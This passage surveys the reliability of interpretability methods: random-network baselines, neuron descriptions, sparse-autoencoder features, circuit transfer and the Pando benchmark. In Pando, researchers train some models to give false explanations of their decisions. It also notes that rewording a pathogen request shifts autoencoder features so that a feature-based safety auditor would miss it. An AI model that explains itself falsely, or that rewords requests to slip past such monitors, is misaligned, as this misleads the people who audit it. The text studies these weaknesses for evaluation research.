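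Passing a good control does not establish that a feature has a specific role in a concept. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a test of whether features are associated with a concept correctly rejected all the meaningless features, but ablation confirmed a specific role in that concept for only some of the features the test accepted.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. If we test 1,000 regions that have no connection with the photographs, about 50 will pass at the usual 5 percent level.

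Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability research has the same problem. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT model with random weights and averaged its activations over each sentence. Several principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) correlated significantly with whether the review was positive or negative. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences with some success.

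The two findings may have different causes. Some of the correlations could be due to chance, as with the fish, because the analysis tested many components in many layers. The probe's success on held-out sentences is harder to attribute to chance and more likely came from traces of words such as "awful" that survived the random weights. Correcting for the number of tests would help with the chance correlations but not with the probe, which calls for a comparison with random networks.

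The paper proposes making that comparison a standard test. Researchers would analyse many randomised copies of a network in the same way and count how often a copy does as well as the trained one. When applied to probes, the test removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. But the paper calls it "a very low bar", since several incompatible explanations could all pass.

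They therefore suggest treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first specify three things: the questions that the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and a measure of error. The best explanation $e$ is the one with the lowest average error,

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{true answer to } q,\ \text{answer implied by } e)\big]$$

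where $q$ is a question and $D$ is the measure of error. For IOI, the questions might be how the logit difference changes when we ablate various sets of heads, and the candidates might be all circuits with up to 30 heads. If one circuit has the lowest error, the task is identifiable. If several tie, more data of the same kind won't separate them, and researchers should report the whole set, much as a clinical trial reports a confidence interval.

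This would make the choices behind a result explicit, including the choice of ablation, which Miller and colleagues found influential. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* presents the framework as a tentative proposal. The framework doesn't specify which questions researchers should ask, and in large models it would still be difficult to find all the circuits that score equally well.

### Do we need a single explanation?

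Having several valid explanations isn't always a defect. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which assume different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues consider a pragmatic position in which an explanation is good if it helps people predict or control the model, even if other explanations would work equally well. They suggest that this partly explains the dispute over patching single directions. Wu and colleagues defended their method as useful for prediction and control, while Makelov and colleagues were concerned with whether it misrepresented the mechanism.

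Different purposes can also require different explanations. For example, whether a circuit should include backup heads can depend on what the explanation is for. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues therefore argue that a network has no single "correct" explanation, although there may be a best one once we fix the questions, the candidate explanations and the measure of error.

The XOR explanations conflict even though they all serve the same purpose, so purpose can't always decide between explanations. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines the use of circuits as evidence submitted to a regulator. It varies seven defensible choices in the analysis and finds that the resulting circuits differ and are not functionally interchangeable. The regulator's picture of the model therefore depends partly on choices unrelated to the model.

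If two explanations predict different effects from the same intervention, researchers can perform the intervention and reject at least one of them. If the explanations agree on every prediction that anyone needs, it may not matter which one we use. Presenting either as the only explanation is still misleading, and Méloux and colleagues list several well-known papers that refer to discovering "the circuit", including Wang and colleagues' study of IOI.

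## Whether an explanation holds on new inputs

Every score described so far depends on which inputs were chosen. The label "detects song titles" for BERT's neuron 221 fitted one dataset but not another. A circuit that scores 87 percent on sentences from 15 templates may do worse on a sixteenth. To find out, researchers have to work out what an explanation implies about other inputs and then test it on them.

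### Descriptions of neurons

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. To score a description, they had GPT-4 use it to guess the neuron's activations on ten passages, then correlated the guesses with the real activations. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) gave a harder test to 300 descriptions sampled from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8.

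They treated each description as a claim that the neuron has a positive activation on all inputs that fit the description and on no others. To test "all", they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each in a sentence. To test "no others", they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and had a language model judge whether the activating words fit the description.

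Precision, the share of inputs fitting the description that activated the neuron, averaged 0.64. Recall, the share of activating inputs that fitted the description, averaged 0.50. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.56, compared with 0 for descriptions paired with random neurons. The descriptions are therefore informative, but neurons often stay inactive on inputs that fit and activate on inputs that don't. For example, the neuron described as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and it was active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

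GPT-4's own scores did not reflect these errors because five of the ten passages Bills and colleagues used contained the neuron's highest activations and the other five were random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Only a random passage containing "2001" would reveal the mistake. If one passage in 1,000 contains it, the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 percent. Huang and colleagues would use "2001" in about half of their test sentences, so precision would fall to about 0.5.

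Their test is strict in counting any activation above zero. If a neuron responds strongly to weekdays and faintly to many other words, the description "weekdays" gets a low recall, though it may still be accurate for the strong responses.

A neuron can also respond to a concept without affecting what the model does with it. To test for an effect, Huang and colleagues chose groups of neurons whose descriptions matched a concept and patched their activations from one prompt into another. If the model uses these neurons to represent the year, patching their activations from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. They ran similar tests for numbers, verbs, times and places.

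On most tasks, these groups had no more effect than random groups of neurons. The descriptions that mentioned numbers did better than random, but far worse than simply choosing the neurons whose activations best tracked the relevant words. The layers did contain neurons that mattered, but the descriptions didn't identify them. Huang and colleagues found no task on which patching a single neuron changed the answer, but Yona and colleagues later found such neurons for well-known names in another model.

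Some descriptions are also too vague to test without first deciding what they cover. "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether the neuron should respond to a question mark, and more than 30 percent of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

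Many researchers now describe the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. The autoencoder computes these features from a model's activation $h$ and then rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad h \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each number in the long list $z$ is the strength of one feature, and the corresponding column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Training keeps most of $z$ at zero, so only a few features are active on any input. Each feature's label summarises texts that activate the feature, so the label can have the same errors as the neuron descriptions.

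Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 give little reason to trust these labels on new text without further tests. One reason for doubt is that Heap and colleagues found high automatic scores for untrained networks. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, point out that the features also depend on the texts used to train the autoencoder. They cite a feature for refusing requests that researchers had found in chat-formatted text, but that did not carry over to web text in the same model.

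*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tests whether features stay the same when a request is reworded. In the main example, the strongest features on a request about culturing a pathogen concern pathogens. After a small change of wording, the strongest features concern workplace culture. A safety auditor who relied on the features would block the original request and allow the reworded one.

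They compared the 20 strongest features before and after each change using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. If 12 of the 20 survive, the index is 12/28, or about 0.43. The averages across each model's layers were:

| Model | One synonym | Synonyms for all content words before the target | Rewritten by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
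| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

For GPT-2, swapping one word for a synonym replaced about nine of the 20 features, and a full rewrite replaced about 15. The autoencoder for Gemma 2 was much more stable.

These changes may reflect real differences in how the model processes the sentences, rather than errors in the autoencoder. Replacing a word with a dictionary synonym can alter a sentence's meaning, and a single replacement changed GPT-2's own next-token prediction 21 percent of the time.

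Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured how closely the autoencoder matches the model. For each layer, they defined a region $\mathcal{H}$ that contains the activations for a sentence and its paraphrases, and looked for the smallest $\delta$ such that

$$\lVert h - \text{SAE}(h) \rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H}$$

This means no coordinate of the reconstruction is off by more than $\delta$ anywhere in the region. Searching for bad cases gives a lower bound on $\delta$, and a verifier like the one Hadad and colleagues used for circuits gives a guaranteed upper bound. For GPT-2's layer 1, the upper bound was typically below 1, which is about as much as paraphrasing changes the model's own activations. Both bounds rose in later layers, so the larger upper bounds there can't be due only to the verifier overestimating the error.

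Retraining the layer 6 autoencoder to limit its error across the whole region lowered the guaranteed bound by about 90 percent and the average number of active features by 81 percent, to 13.9. Yet the verifier could guarantee for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would survive a paraphrase. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to the model's own sensitivity to wording. Their guarantees cover one layer at a time. They concern the numbers the autoencoder produces, so a feature could satisfy them and still have the wrong label.

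### Simplified models outside the training data

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, examined simpler substitutes for part of a model. They trained small two-layer transformers to close brackets in strings such as "[ { } ]", with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The first layer appears to compute each position's nesting depth. An attention head in the second layer then uses this depth to find the most recent bracket still open.

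To simplify this head, they kept only the directions along which its queries and keys varied most in a sample of training strings. On strings with familiar arrangements of brackets, four directions were enough for the simplified model to make nearly the same predictions as the original. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated what the model had learned.

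Friedman and colleagues found the opposite error in another simplification, which forced the head to give all its attention to one position. The simplified model matched the original well except on strings nested more deeply than any in training. On those strings, the original closed about 75 percent of the brackets correctly, and the simplified model did slightly better.

Keeping only the most variable directions can fail because a direction that hardly varies in the training sample may carry a distinction that matters for other inputs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates this with a small network that computes an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only two directions, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept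 at least four.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained on Java functions and tested on other programming languages. The gaps seemed larger for predictions that require a precise rule, such as matching brackets, than for those that several nearby clues can support. The researchers trained all of these models for the study, so the results don't establish how large the gaps would be in a general-purpose language model.

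### Circuits tested on other versions of a task

Automatic circuit searches usually average each edge's importance over all the prompts in a dataset and return one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show that this can merge two mechanisms. One of their tasks was addition. Another was entity binding, in which the prompt states which object is in which box and the model has to name the object in one of them. They searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for circuits containing 5 percent of its edges and scored them with the ratio used in MIB, for which 1 is ideal:

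| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks are nearly useless on each other's prompts, but the circuit from the mixed dataset does well on both. About 70 percent of its edges belong to only one of the two separate circuits, so it is mostly a combination of them. Measuring its faithfulness does not reveal this. The effect is common, but with a cruder search method it was absent in two of nine pairs of tasks.

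The same thing could happen within a single task if the model handles some prompts differently from others. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks and tested the circuit for one variant on prompts from another. They counted the transfer as a failure if the circuit scored lower than the second variant's own circuit by more than chance differences between test prompts could explain. Of 136 pairs of variants, the circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7.

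For IOI, they tested 21 pairs across three models. Three pairs transferred in both directions, 14 in one and 4 in neither. The clearest failures came from replacing names with letters, as in "When Person X and Person Y went to the store", with a letter as the right answer. Transfer between names and letters failed in both directions in every model:

| Model | Letter prompts: circuit from names | Letter prompts: circuit from letters | Name prompts: circuit from letters | Name prompts: circuit from names |
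|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.93 |

In GPT-2, the failure persisted when Rai and colleagues ablated each edge directly instead of estimating its effect, so it isn't specific to one search method. But the transferred circuits recover more than half of the behaviour, which suggests that the two mechanisms share parts. The two GPT-2 circuits have a Jaccard index of 0.30, compared with 0.58 for circuits from two halves of the same dataset and 0.03 for random circuits of this size.

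The one-way failures are weaker evidence of different mechanisms. In GPT-2, the circuit found on sentences that mention the repeated name first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to") scored higher on four of the six other variants than those variants' own circuits did. On passive sentences, it scored 0.85 and the dedicated circuit scored 0.52. The search had evidently missed a better circuit for passive sentences, so a poor search may also explain some of the failures to transfer. The criterion also counts only shortfalls, so a circuit that scores 1.35 on another variant's prompts passes even though it exaggerates the model's behaviour.

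As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose recording which edges matter most for each prompt, clustering prompts with similar patterns, and finding a separate circuit for each cluster. In the seven pairs that failed in both directions, all of the IOI prompts and 87 to 99 percent of the entity-binding prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50 percent for random groups.

The circuits from these clusters were less clearly distinct. Different circuits clearly accounted for different variants in only four of the seven pairs, and random groups showed some division in two pairs. For pairs that transferred in at least one direction, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. In these tests, the researchers also had to tell the algorithm how many variants to look for. They treat the clusters as hypotheses about where mechanisms differ, which further experiments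 would have to confirm.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

An average over a mixed dataset can also mislead about the effect of an intervention. Suppose an intervention raises the probability of the right answer by 30 percentage points on 70 of 100 prompts and lowers it by 20 points on the other 30. The average effect is (70 × 30 − 30 × 20) / 100 = 15 points. The claim that the intervention makes the right answer more likely is true on average but false for 30 of the 100 prompts.

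*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, reports two real cases. The first involved steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations to make a behaviour more likely. On a dataset about belief in gun rights, the average rose smoothly as the steering became stronger, but a significant fraction of examples moved the other way. In the second, ablation suggested that an autoencoder feature was important for IOI, but the feature was involved only in sentences that mention the repeated name first.

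The note gives no figures for either case. It recommends reporting the variance of faithfulness scores as well as the average, because the scores also vary widely between prompts. High variance doesn't show which prompts differ or why. The note warns against removing prompts until the rest agree, because that would be choosing the data to fit the hypothesis.

### Predicting what the model will do

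Lee and colleagues argue that an explanation should predict behaviour on inputs not used to develop it. They imagine a translation model trained on texts in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine words could then represent either "doctor" or "male". Only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession. The two explanations predict the same behaviour on the training texts but different behaviour on a sentence about a female doctor.

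Wang and colleagues derived a prediction of this kind from the IOI circuit. If GPT-2 small finds the right name by excluding the repeated one, repeating the right name as well should confuse it. They split the usual sentence in two and put a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the halves, so that both names occur twice before the model has to answer. In the controls, the middle sentence mentions John instead:

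| Passage | Logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the wrong name | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the right name | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The control shows that the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors, so the circuit correctly predicted the direction of the effect. It did not predict the size. A model that dropped every repeated name would have no name left to output, but GPT-2 still ranked the right name higher more than three-quarters of the time. Wang and colleagues don't fully understand why. They note that the S-Inhibition Heads also attend to the second "Mary", which their analysis didn't cover. They also note that someone could have found these passages without knowing the circuit.

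The weakness does not seem to extend to larger models. One of the IOI variants that Rai and colleagues tested also repeats the right name in an extra clause. GPT-2 small correctly answered 68.4 percent of these prompts, Qwen2.5-7B 99.8 percent, and Llama-3.1-8B all of them.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested more systematically whether looking inside a model improves predictions. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from descriptions with ten named fields. Each copy learned a hidden decision tree that used one to four of the fields. They also trained a third of the copies to explain their decisions truthfully and another third to give false explanations based on unrelated fields. The remaining third received no training in explanation.

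The three groups make it possible to separate what a tool adds from what someone could learn by asking the model. Let $D$ be a set of example decisions, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output and $Y$ the model's answer to a new input $X$. Zhong and colleagues prove that adding $W$ can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where $I$ is the information that $W$ provides about $Y$ beyond what $D$, $V$ and $X$ already provide. If a truthful explanation already gives away the whole rule, $I$ is zero and no tool can help.

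In each test, GPT-5.1 received ten inputs with the model's decisions, plus at most one extra source of information about them, and wrote down a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied the rule to 90 other inputs. The percentages of decisions predicted correctly, each with a margin of error of about two points, were:

| Extra information | No trained explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
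| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Labelled autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model had learned to explain itself truthfully, asking it worked best. Otherwise, the best sources were gradients, which measure how sensitive the decision is to each field, and relevance patching, a related method. Autoencoder features and circuit tracing did not reliably improve on the ten examples alone.

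Even the gains from gradients were small. A simple program that didn't use the models' internals scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 percent by taking a vote among decision trees consistent with the ten examples. It had the advantage of searching only decision trees, the correct type of rule. Relevance patching helped more with identifying the fields in the rule. In models without trained explanations, it raised the F1 score for this from 61.6 to 78.4 percent, while autoencoder features raised it only to 63.2. Accuracy rose less, partly because ten examples often aren't enough to determine the rule's exact thresholds.

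To find out why the tools differed, Zhong and colleagues examined the importance scores each tool gave to the fields in the car-buying models. Whether a field was part of the rule explained about 56 percent of the variation in the scores from relevance patching, but at most about 2 percent for autoencoder features. The features could indicate that a description mentioned the car's colour, but not whether colour affected the decision. Huang and colleagues found the same gap between responding to a concept and affecting the model's answer.

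The benchmark uses a small model, clearly labelled fields and simple rules. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail under such favourable conditions are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. However, the sparse autoencoders were ready-made for Gemma 2 and were not trained on the 720 fine-tuned copies, so they may have had no features for the newly learned rules. The result is stronger evidence against using existing features to audit a newly fine-tuned model than against sparse autoencoders in general.
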